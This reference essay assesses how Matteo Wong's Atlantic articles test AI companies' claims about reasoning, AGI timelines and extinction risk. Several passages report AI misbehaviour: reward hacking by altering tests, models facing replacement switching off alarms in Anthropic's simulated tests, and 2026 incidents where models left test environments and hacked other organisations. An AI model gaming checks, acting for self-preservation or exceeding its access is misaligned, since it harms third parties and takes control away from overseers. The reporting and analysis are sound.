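# Matteo Wong's Atlantic reporting on AI progress and industry claims

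## Who Matteo Wong is and how Wong checks AI companies' claims

Matteo Wong covers artificial intelligence as a staff writer at The Atlantic, an American magazine. AI companies say that their programs can reason, that these programs may soon cure cancer or endanger humanity, and that the companies are being careful. Wong compares such claims with what the products do and with what outside researchers think.

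Wong joined The Atlantic in June 2022 as an assistant editor on its science, technology and health team, as Ahmed reported in *The Atlantic hires Wong as assistant editor* (2022). Wong had recently graduated from Harvard and had been a writer, associate magazine editor and magazine chair at the student paper, The Harvard Crimson. By August 2026, Wong was a staff writer and had been a guest on the New York public radio station WNYC for *When AI Models Go Rogue*, a segment about dangerous mistakes at some of the biggest AI companies.

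Wong's main articles on the companies' claims, all in The Atlantic, are these:

- June 2, 2023: *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, on the executives who signed a public warning that AI could wipe out humanity.
- December 6, 2024: *The GPT Era Is Already Ending*, on OpenAI's o1 and the claim that it can reason.
- August 21, 2025: *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, on "AI doomers", an informal word, which many of them reject, for people who think AI may well wipe out humanity.
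- January 28, 2026: *Anthropic Is at War With Itself*, a profile of a company that warns about AI while building it.
- February 2026: *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*, on forecasts that AI will soon match people.
- August 12, 2026: *It May Be Time to Panic About AI*, on AI models that broke out of their test systems and hacked other companies.

In 2023, Wong called the AI apocalypse science fiction. In August 2026, Wong wrote that it was past time to start worrying and that the crisis began on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI announced a new type of model.

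### The basic terms

A large language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text. It learns the statistical relationships between words from enormous amounts of writing and builds a reply one piece at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on such models.

A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI's first was o1. The further training uses reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt a huge number of problems and strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works where a computer can check the answer, as with a proof or a piece of code. It works less well for poetry and persuasion, which can't be checked that way. The model may also learn to get good scores without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model told to write efficient software may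 alter the test so that it always passes.

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer as well as answering questions. Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now split a job among dozens or hundreds of agents, which may work together for hours or days.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. Scores depend heavily on the test conditions. OpenAI advertised that an o1 model had beaten most humans on a coding test. Wong pointed out in the o1 article that the model needed to be allowed 10,000 submissions per problem to do this, while the human contestants were allowed 50.

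Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Neither has an agreed test, and companies define AGI differently. Wong calls both notions "squishy".

### Three kinds of claim

Companies make claims about what a model can do now, forecasts of benefit or danger, and claims about their own conduct. Each needs different evidence. (The sorting is this reference's and not Wong's, whose articles often run all of them together.)

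Outsiders can in principle check claims about what a model can do now. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called o1 "the smartest model in the world", they could have given o1 and its rivals fresh problems under the same conditions and compared the results. If o1 did best across a wide range of work, that would support Altman. It would count against his claim if o1's lead vanished once every model got the same number of tries, or if o1 had already seen the answers. It also matters whether a company means that a model *can* do something or that it *reliably* does. One correct proof of a hard theorem shows that a model can prove hard theorems, even if it failed a hundred other times. But someone who wants the model to keep a firm's accounts needs to know how often it fails, and a single impressive demonstration doesn't show that.

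Many forecasts give a date but don't describe the predicted event precisely enough for people to agree later whether it happened. In *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*, Wong compared the executives' views. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AGI could arrive by the end of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it might take another decade, and Altman said it "kind of went whooshing by" already. The end of 2026 is now weeks away, but as long as the executives disagree about what would count as AGI, two fair-minded people could look at the same machine in January and disagree about whether Amodei's forecast came true.

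Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to check. If someone puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent, humanity's survival doesn't prove them wrong, and nobody would be alive to confirm the forecast if extinction happened. But outsiders can check whether the steps leading to a predicted catastrophe occur. In one scenario that Wong described in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, a superintelligent AI kills humans with biological weapons in mid-2030. AI would first have to become far more capable and escape its makers' control, and both developments would leave evidence well before 2030. If capabilities stalled, or if developers found dependable ways to control their systems, the forecast would look much weaker.

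Claims about a company's conduct are best checked against what it did when being careful meant delay or expense. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate panel that government regulation would be critical. Days later Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI could "cease operating" in the European Union if its AI rules were too strict, and after a backlash wrote that the company had no plans to leave. These events show that Altman's general statement to the Senate committed OpenAI to little. They do not prove that Altman's support for regulation was insincere, since a person can want some rules and dislike others.

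Companies hold most of the evidence about conduct, so a clean public record does little to confirm a claim of good behavior, though a documented breach can disprove it. After OpenAI's models hacked another company in 2026, Wong spoke to Alexander Meinke, head of research at the safety organization Apollo Research. Meinke said developers ought to be able to rule out that an AI was plotting a takeover during training, but the actual answer was "I don't know. Nobody checked."

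### Four checks and their limits

Wong interviews people inside the companies. For the o1 article, Wong had several conversations with OpenAI employees, including Mark Chen, then a vice president of research, who argued that "prediction leads to understanding" because a model has to grasp something about plot and character to finish a story well. A reporter can learn from such interviews how a company thinks its technology works, but can't establish from them that the company is right. Wong seems well aware of this, writing that OpenAI "believes, or wants its users and investors to believe" that it has found something new.

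Spending time with insiders can also show that they mean what they say. In *AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event*, an Atlantic colleague recalled Wong's finding that politics and the economy hardly matter to people who expect superintelligence soon. This is decent evidence that talk of superintelligence isn't all marketing, though sincere people are often wrong.

The company also controls reporters' access. When Wong sent OpenAI questions about the 2026 hack, the company only pointed to a video of a conference talk by two of its researchers. In the talk, the researchers disclosed that the models had begun maneuvering months earlier than outsiders knew. That admission was quite damaging to OpenAI, so it deserves more trust than a boast would.

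Wong also asks outside researchers. For the 2023 article on extinction warnings, Wong quoted five critics of the industry's rhetoric, including the computational linguist Emily Bender and Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker. Wong also quoted two people who took the danger seriously, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that wrote the warning. The August 2026 article quotes four outside experts, all of them worried. Wong calls the experts independent, but Meinke's organization has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Alex Stamos is the security chief of an AI-coding company, Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which exists partly to warn about AI, and Jason Hausenloy works at the Center for AI Safety. Wong discloses all these affiliations, and none of them makes the experts wrong. Still, different sources could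 have produced a rather different article in either year.

Outside experts can catch a company's overstatement and explain a mechanism that the company has left vague, but their forecasts deserve less weight. Many of the experts Wong consulted in 2023 doubted that AI would progress much beyond its abilities at the time, and they were badly wrong. They were more reliable when they described harms that had already happened, such as biased facial recognition, because they could draw on years of research.

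Trying the product is the easiest check, and it suits claims about what the product can do now. Wong assessed o1 partly from a user's point of view, writing that an average user might not notice much difference between it and the models that ChatGPT ran on by default. This was probably true, but it was a poor guide to what mattered. In the same article, several independent researchers told Wong that o1 was a notable departure from older models. The gains were in difficult mathematics and code, which an average user seldom asks for. A reporter's trial can show that a product failed at some task on some day, but not how often it fails, and reporters can't try models that a company keeps internal. Wong's 2023 and August 2026 articles on danger contain no trials, and it is hard to see how the second could have included any, since the models that did the hacking included internal ones.

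Wong's most characteristic check is to ask who gains if people believe a claim. In the 2023 article, Wong argued that an extinction warning from an AI company works as a "tacit advertisement", because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Wong asked the question again in August 2026, noting that OpenAI expected to go public soon and that stories about unstoppable AI might appeal to investors.

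A company's motive to exaggerate is a good reason to want evidence from somebody else, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Companies sometimes profit from saying true things, and Wong reported that Altman had written about the threat before OpenAI existed. If warning of danger counts as advertising and playing it down counts as protecting sales, a company's motive can explain either statement, and the reader has to go back to the other evidence. Wong did so in August 2026, raising the question of motive and then setting it aside because the hacks had happened.

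### The Atlantic's partnership with OpenAI

The question of who gains also applies to The Atlantic. On May 29, 2024, the magazine announced a partnership with OpenAI, which Wong writes about most critically in several of these articles. According to OpenAI's *A content and product partnership with The Atlantic* (2024), ChatGPT can draw on Atlantic articles in its answers, with attribution and a link. In return, The Atlantic's product team gets privileged access to OpenAI's technology, and the magazine gets a voice in how OpenAI presents news.

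Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) reports that The Atlantic's deal with OpenAI runs for several years and, more contentiously, lets OpenAI train its models on the magazine's archive. Neither side disclosed the terms. Axios thought it safe to assume that OpenAI was paying, since it had paid in earlier deals with publishers.

In the NewsGuild of New York's *The Atlantic Union alarmed, demands answers after licensing, product deal with OpenAI* (2024), the magazine's unionized employees said they had learned of the deal largely from outside sources and that both companies had refused to answer questions about its terms. They asked management to show them the terms and hold a meeting. The Atlantic ran an article about the deal by Damon Beres, *A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI* (2024), on the day it was announced, which suggests that the magazine's owner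 was not intent on silencing criticism of its new partner.

Wong discloses The Atlantic's relationship with OpenAI inside the articles. In the December 2024 article on o1, Wong noted in parentheses that The Atlantic had recently entered into a "corporate partnership" with OpenAI. In August 2026, Wong wrote that OpenAI "has a content-licensing agreement with The Atlantic". The later wording is more informative because it specifies that the deal covers content licensing, but it omits the product work that OpenAI announced in 2024. Neither disclosure indicates how much money is involved.

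These articles show no sign that the deal softened Wong's coverage. Wong was no gentler on OpenAI after May 2024 than before it, and no gentler on OpenAI than on its rivals. Wong ended the o1 article by describing OpenAI's growth as a "speculative flywheel" that might keep turning whether or not there was real intelligence underneath. In August 2026 Wong reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all hacked other companies, and gave OpenAI's case by far the most space.

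The Atlantic's deal with OpenAI could still affect which articles its editors choose not to commission, and readers can't see those choices. Harsh coverage is also weaker evidence of independence than it seems if Wong was right to argue in 2023 that frightening talk about AI makes the product seem more powerful, because an alarming article about OpenAI's models may then help the company. There is also pressure against favoring OpenAI, since Wong's unionized colleagues publicly accused it of training on news articles without permission. It is probably sensible to accept the facts Wong reports about OpenAI when a named person or public document supports them, and to compare Wong's judgments of the company with those of writers whose employers have no deal with it.

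## Claims that AI can reason and will soon match people

OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024 and said it could reason. Wong, who had been interviewing OpenAI's staff since the spring, examined the claim a day later in *The GPT Era Is Already Ending*. During those months, the company had changed its explanation of how its programs become intelligent.

### Parrots and rats

In the spring, Mark Chen told Wong that "prediction leads to understanding". His evidence was that programs trained only to predict had picked up other abilities. One that predicted the next pixel of an image could distinguish dogs from planes, and another, trained to predict the text of Amazon reviews, could identify positive ones. Anthropic had also found a network inside Claude that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both words and pictures.

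Wong answered that a program can make a video of a cat without knowing anything about cats. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, had given one cat a third front leg. GPT-4 was far better at making acronyms from the first letter of each word than from the second. Anyone who understood the rule could do both, so GPT-4's training data probably just contained many more first-letter acronyms.

Both sides can be right, since Chen's examples suggest that a predictor can form concepts without being taught them, and Wong's suggest that those concepts are patchy. The more pressing problem for OpenAI was that prediction seemed to be yielding less progress. Several news organizations had reported that bigger models were no longer reliably better.

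In September Chen told Wong that the older models had a "core gap". They had learned to imitate human writing, whereas o1 had learned to produce, or at least simulate, its own thoughts. OpenAI kept the details secret, so Wong inferred the method from outside researchers, independent tests and the company's public hints. OpenAI had probably used reinforcement learning, which Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compared to a chess program playing a million games. The model also spends longer on each answer, trying several approaches before choosing one.

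Wong compared the older models to parrots, which repeat patterns, and o1 to a rat that has run 10,000 mazes and learned when to double back. Chen called this "a good first approximation". His agreement was a partial retreat from what he had said in the spring, since OpenAI would have had less need for a new kind of training if prediction alone led to understanding.

Outside researchers disagreed about how much had changed. Emily Bender called the technology "a magic trick" and compared o1's method to a million monkeys typing until they produce Shakespeare. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, considered o1 "categorically different" from its predecessors. Others saw improvement but still found familiar weaknesses. Tom McCoy, a computational linguist at Yale, found that o1 was better at cracking a code when the answer was a grammatical sentence than when it was a jumble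 of words. Researchers at Apple found that o1 miscalculated the price of some bread and muffins when they mentioned that the buyer planned to donate some of them.

These are good reasons to call o1's reasoning brittle, but weaker reasons to deny that it was reasoning. Human codebreakers also find a sentence easier to decipher than a jumble, and irrelevant details in word problems trip up many schoolchildren.

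Altman had joked that humans are "stochastic parrots" too, using Bender's phrase for programs that string words together by statistics. Wong called the comparison "plainly asinine", but thought it just as ridiculous to dismiss the technology as mere statistics. Wong accepted that o1 was a real departure but doubted that it understood much. Wong argued that OpenAI and its investors didn't need it to understand much, as long as the products kept improving.

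The article's most useful observation is that o1's gains came in subjects where a computer can confirm the answer. Wong suggested that o1 might therefore be further from general intelligence than ChatGPT was. OpenAI's own *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, reported a similar pattern. Human judges compared answers without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the o1 preview by a wide margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some tasks that were mainly about language.

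### The coding test

Wong complained that o1 needed 10,000 submissions per problem, when human contestants got 50. He was referring to the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for the world's best school-age programmers. OpenAI entered a version of o1 that it had trained further for programming, and the same post gives that model's scores under both limits.

| Contest | Submissions allowed | Result |
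|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | 50 per problem, picked at random | 156 points on average |
| Olympiad | 50 per problem, picked by OpenAI's selection method | 213 points, 49th percentile |
| Olympiad | 10,000 per problem | 362.14 points, above the gold-medal threshold |
| Simulated contests from the site Codeforces | 10 | Better than 93 percent of competitors |

Wong was narrowly right that o1 needed the looser submission limit to beat most contestants, because it scored at the 49th percentile under their rules. That made it about average in a very strong field, though a reader could easily think it was hopeless without the extra tries. With 10,000 submissions it earned a gold-medal score, which is much better than beating "most humans". Wong also left out the model's Codeforces result, where it did very well with only 10 submissions.

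On the other hand, the 50-submission score makes the model look better than it is, for a reason Wong didn't mention. The model wrote far more than 50 programs for each problem, and OpenAI's software chose which to submit, partly by running them on test cases. In *o1-ioi and o3 in competitive programming*, Saengja, who won a bronze medal at the 2013 Olympiad, puts the number at 10,000 for each part of a problem. Choosing well added nearly 60 points. No teenager can write thousands of programs in ten hours and submit the best, so the model and the human contestants weren't competing on equal terms.

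The thousands of failed attempts matter a lot to someone asking whether o1 thinks like a good programmer, but someone who just wants working code, and has a computer to test it, can discard them. Wong recognized this too, writing that OpenAI saw the ability to spend unlimited time and resources as an advantage that machines have over people. An OpenAI engineer, posting on Codeforces as yummy, was more modest than the company's advertising, explaining that the gold-level programs were the best of 10,000 and that there was "still a ways to go until top human performance".

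OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, did not need the special allowance. Saengja reports that it scored 395.64 on the same Olympiad problems within the ordinary limit of 50 submissions, more than the earlier model had managed with 10,000. At the 2025 finals of the ICPC, the top programming contest for university students, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Wong had caught OpenAI presenting one result generously, but within a year there was strong evidence that the ability was real.

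Wong also worried that steady gains on a difficult mathematics exam, a qualifier for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, required exponentially more computing power, as OpenAI's charts showed. According to OpenAI's post, o1 averaged 74 percent on the exam with one attempt per question. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83 percent, and using a scoring program to rank 1,000 answers raised it to 93 percent. The first 63 extra attempts therefore added 9 percentage points and the next 936 added 10, even with a better way of choosing among them. Wong concluded that the maze rats "may hit a wall, eventually". But a curve like this describes one model, and a better-trained successor can start from a higher point, as o3 did.

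### Did reasoning models hit a wall?

In August 2025 Wong suggested that the previous year's breakthrough in reasoning and agents "may already be hitting its limits". OpenAI had just launched GPT-5, and Wong reported on trying it in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*. The model appeared able to do new mathematics and answer tough medical questions accurately. But in tests by Wong and other users, it couldn't reliably count the B's in "blueberry", draw a remotely accurate map or do basic arithmetic. OpenAI soon patched some of these faults.

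This was a reasonable guess at the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes, up from 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous leader. The day before Wong's article appeared, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that there had been decent arguments for expecting 8 hours by then. Greenblatt judged that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, but without any very large jumps.

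The guess was wrong. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours by early 2026, and that its successor, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure is roughly twelve times GPT-5's from fifteen months earlier, though the change of tasks makes the comparison inexact.

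AI improved even faster at mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 percent when the set launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's Chinese-language report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of its September 2026 model, gives a score of 98 percent on a revised version of the set.

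There are several objections to the time-horizon figures:

- **Equal multiples aren't equally hard.** Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early growth look less impressive. It doesn't do the same for growth since GPT-5, which was already past the easy stretch.
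- **The exact horizons are shaky.** ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that size would turn 27 hours into anything from 12 to 62. The doubling time barely moved, however, and it is the doubling time that bears on whether progress had stalled.
- **Real work is messier than tests.** Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

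Naam's objection is the most serious of these. If it is right, a business should expect far less from a model than the headline number suggests. But it is about how much office work models can do, and Naam's figures for OpenAI also rose between June and October 2026, though more slowly than the forecasts.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The uncertainty is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times, and METR observed no strong diminishing returns, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much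 of the assessment on trust.

Wong's earlier point about checkable subjects has held up much better than the suggestion of a wall. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are getting better at work that is hard to score, so the gap may be temporary, but it remained two years after Wong described it.

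### What a miscounted letter proves

GPT-5 did miscount the B's in "blueberry," but a language model that can't count letters may still be able to do serious mathematics. Language models read text in chunks that are often several letters long, so spelling is oddly hard for them and is a poor guide to their other abilities. Failing to count would be better evidence that a person can't do mathematics, because nearly everyone who can prove a theorem can also count. Wong didn't use the miscount to dismiss GPT-5's new mathematics, and mentioned both in the same sentence. People also shouldn't assume that a model which proves theorems will get easy things right, since these abilities don't go together in models as they do in people.

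To measure how often models fail at easy tasks, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test at Google, described in *Humanity's First Exam*. They started from widely shared social media posts of AI mistakes, evidence much like Wong's trials, and wrote new questions of the same kind. Each question belongs to a family of four close variants, so a company can't do well just by fixing the one example that went viral.

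The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants, the average fell to 85.8 percent. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 percent. Small error rates add up over repeated answers, so a model that is right 97 percent of the time will get four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time if its errors are random.

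These figures probably overstate how often models fail at easy things, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had gotten it wrong. They also left out image generation, so the exam doesn't test whether models have learned to draw maps. But it gives some support to Wong's sense that reasoning has limits, because visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting models think for longer helped much less there than with text.

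Isolated successes can mislead in the same way. AI solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, disproving the unit distance conjecture in May and the Jacobian conjecture in July. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom point out that companies announce such successes but not their failures, which leaves "a numerator without a denominator". To measure the success rate, they gave five models the same 68 unsolved problems and a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), and the other four models solved none.

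Solving two of 68 problems that no mathematician had solved is remarkable for a machine working alone on a small budget. The rate is far below the 98 percent reported on FrontierMath Tier 4, but Tier 4 problems have known answers. The result is also a much better guide than the announcements for a mathematician deciding whether to give a problem to an AI.

### Dates for AGI

By February 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies no longer agreed on when AGI would arrive, Wong reported in *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* Less than two years earlier, they had all expected it by the late 2020s. Elon Musk of xAI and Amodei still agreed on the end of 2026, but Hassabis and Altman did not. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" because he considers AGI overhyped. Wong took the differing dates as a sign that nobody had clearly defined these ideas.

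Altman and Hassabis could look at the same public models, yet Altman thought AGI had arrived while Hassabis thought it was up to ten years off. They can hardly have meant the same thing by the term. Disagreement about a future date wouldn't by itself show that the term is vague, since seismologists can disagree about when the next big earthquake will come and still know exactly what they mean by one.

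Even so, a vague forecast can rule things out. "Bald" is a vague word, but a man who predicts that he will be bald by 50 is wrong if he reaches 50 with a full head of hair. Amodei's forecast would have failed on any reasonable definition if AI had stalled at the level of GPT-5. It would have succeeded on any definition if AI now did every office job better than the people who hold them. The forecast therefore had some content, and Amodei was right about the direction of AI progress, while Wong was wrong about it in August 2025. But AI has ended up between those two outcomes, so whether the forecast came true depends on the definition used.

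Whether AI already matches people depends largely on the definition chosen. In February 2026 the forum post *AGI is Here* listed what its author would have asked of AGI back in 2018, including novel reasoning, planning and the ability to achieve goals, and declared that the latest models qualified. OpenAI's more demanding standard requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Yet when it launched GPT-6 Astra, it advertised a score of 99.9 percent on a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-3. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that the puzzles' makers recorded only 62.7 percent with their standard software, and that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of professional work. Under either setup, the puzzle score is weak evidence of how well Astra does economically valuable work.

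Forecasts of AI progress can be specific enough to check. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be under 40 hours. By March, Cotra thought this was much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original estimate, though it was measured on different tasks. Executives who predict AGI can fairly be criticized for not making forecasts that can be checked this way, but the vagueness of their forecasts is not a reason to expect little change.

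Some of the promises about AI are much easier to check because they don't depend on a definition of intelligence. Wong wrote that the system Amodei and Musk expected might bring cancer cures, and a clinical trial can show whether a new drug helps patients. But a drug trial takes years, while a computer can check a proof in minutes, and the training behind reasoning models works best when the answer comes back quickly. These models' record in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about how soon they will lead to cures.

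## Warnings that AI could wipe out humanity

Wong dismissed extinction warnings in June 2023, found them harder to dismiss in August 2025 and shared much of the alarm by August 2026. Throughout this period, Wong distrusted the companies that issue the warnings.

### June 2023: extinction as a decoy

On May 30, 2023, hundreds of executives, researchers and public figures, including Altman and Bill Gates, signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety. It asked the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Wong replied three days later in *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, which The Atlantic also ran as *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy*. The argument has four premises:

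1. AI companies gain from the warning. It makes their products seem powerful, and it lets them tell later critics that they had begged for regulation.
2. AI already hurts people, through biased medical diagnoses and hiring software, financial scams and nonconsensual pornography.
3. Talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms and toward a new AI agency. Deborah Raji, a Mozilla fellow who studies algorithmic bias, thought such an agency would take decades to establish. Meredith Whittaker expected the companies to hollow it out.
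4. Extinction isn't a realistic prospect, because new models are only incrementally better than old ones.

Wong concluded that governments should deal with AI's present harms, partly by enforcing existing civil rights, consumer protection and copyright laws.

The fourth premise matters most because if AI might kill everyone, a government that works on preventing this isn't neglecting something more important. Whittaker told Wong that newer models just had more data and parameters, without "fundamental step changes" in how they worked. That was a fair description in 2023, but it stopped being true when OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024.

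The claim that warnings about extinction distract from AI's existing harms also looks weaker now. In 2023 Wong quoted Raji's complaint that people listened to Altman, but gave no evidence that lawmakers who worried about extinction did less about biased software. Two years later Wong reported that groups founded to prevent an apocalypse had taken up privacy, deepfakes and automation. The two concerns can still compete for a legislature's time, but people who worry about one seem fairly willing to worry about the other.

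### Who else gives the warning

Wong's suspicion about motives fits the executives reasonably well. According to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, by August 2025 they had moved from warning about extinction to describing Chinese AI as a greater threat than rogue AI, which is an argument for developing AI faster. Someone who sincerely expected AI to kill everyone would have had little reason to change the subject, though the executives may only have noticed that politicians had lost interest.

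But people who don't sell AI give the same warning. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, told Wong in 2023 that with an existential risk "we may have one chance, and that's it". Nonprofits such as Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety have a motive of their own, since they would struggle to raise money if nobody feared a catastrophe. Still, a scientist, a charity and a company about to sell shares don't all have the same motive, so the companies' motive can't explain why they agree. They could all be wrong for a shared reason, such as having talked mostly to one another, but a critic would have to show that by examining their argument.

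The requests that accompany warnings also help in judging them. In 2023 Emily Bender wondered why anyone who thought AI so dangerous was still building it, and the companies' proposals at the time were vague and undemanding. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune, 2026). This would be an odd form of advertising, because slower development would delay products their employers hope to sell. The signers may still be partly self-interested, since a government-run slowdown might protect the leading companies from new competitors.

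### August 2025: harder to dismiss

The people Wong interviewed for the 2025 article had become more fatalistic. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said "we've run out of time" to develop adequate technical safeguards. He compared the companies' precautions to talking about seat belts while driving toward a cliff. Wong described the past few years as terrifying for Soares and Hendrycks. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, thought the world was two years away from "something we could lose control over" and said the companies still had no plan to prevent it. His institute had given every leading AI company a D or an F for its preparations against the worst dangers.

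Wong thought the doomers had become more persuasive partly because of how they presented their case. A long report with data and appendices is harder to dismiss than a one-sentence statement. Vice President J. D. Vance had read one such report, the scenario *AI 2027*. Wong criticized its "rambling footnotes" and noted that two of its authors had already pushed back their predicted date for superintelligence.

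Much of the further evidence came from simulated tests that researchers had designed to bring out bad behavior. In one, Anthropic put an imaginary executive in a room with life-threatening temperature and oxygen levels. The models, facing replacement by a system with different goals, frequently switched off the room's alarms. Such tests show that a model can behave terribly in a situation set up by a researcher, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. A model may also behave differently if it can tell that the situation is fictional.

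Wong's other evidence came from real life. Chatbots seemed to be driving some people into psychotic episodes. A Meta chatbot had flirted with an elderly man and persuaded him to visit "her" in New York, and he died after a fall on the way. Wong wrote that AI products had "already, in a sense, gone rogue". This is true only in a loose sense, because nothing suggests that the chatbot was acting against Meta's wishes when it flirted with a customer. The man's death is a strong reason to regulate companies like Meta, but it's poor evidence that a future AI will escape its makers' control.

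Raji, whom Wong interviewed again, made a related objection. Raji considered these systems tools, and thought that a model in a hospital, school or federal agency was more dangerous because of its shortcomings. It can make a biased decision or mislead someone without being superintelligent. Raji's view had also shifted a little. In 2023 Raji had called the extinction story a distraction, but now told Wong that today's shortcomings could "blow up into bigger problems tomorrow".

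Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, argued that if companies can't prove that relatively weak systems are safe, they can't expect far more powerful ones to be safe. This is persuasive if models become harder to control as they improve. They might not, since a more capable model may also be better at working out what people want. The incidents of 2026 provided some evidence on this question.

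### The case for oversight without extinction

Wong ended the 2025 article by arguing that, extinction aside, the greatest reason to take the doomers seriously was that "a tiny number of individuals" were shaping a hugely consequential technology with very little public input or oversight. Russell told Wong that hairdressers face more regulation than AI companies do.

AI affects a great many people, a few executives control it and the public has little say, which is reason enough to regulate it even for people who don't believe it could cause extinction. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had made much the same point in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, on the day of the extinction statement. They thought the greatest risks came from the people who control the technology, and they offered this as an objection to the doomers. Wong had therefore found a reason to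 side with the doomers about regulation, but not to believe their forecast.

The forecast also matters for deciding how strict oversight should be. If the worst AI can do is defraud or discriminate against people, audits and lawsuits may be enough, because a court can compensate the victims afterward. No court can compensate anyone after an extinction, so even a fairly small chance of one could justify stopping some research before anything has gone wrong. Newton reported in *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026) that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban the development of superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. A voter who only wanted AI executives to answer to the public would more naturally ask for licenses and inspections.

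### August 2026: models that left their tests

OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that several of its models had left a test environment and reached the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked its own tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems.

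Wong (2026), in *It May Be Time to Panic About AI*, argued from these events as follows:

1. The best models have become extremely good at hacking. Alex Stamos expected criminals and spies to be using swarms of AI agents "in a matter of months".
2. Companies train models to reach a solution by whatever means earns a good score, so the models learn to break rules.
3. The companies can't reliably notice or stop this, and depend on other AI models to help them watch. OpenAI used AI to review more than 7 billion actions by its agents.
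4. Agents increasingly work in large groups, which are harder to monitor than single agents and may come to put the group's success ahead of human instructions.

Wong concluded that any of the thousands of tests companies run during development could lead to an accidental hack or sabotage. A model might take money from a bank account, or subtly alter the results of a clinical trial to win approval for a drug. A swarm that took over a data center might steal corporate secrets and spread misinformation on a huge scale.

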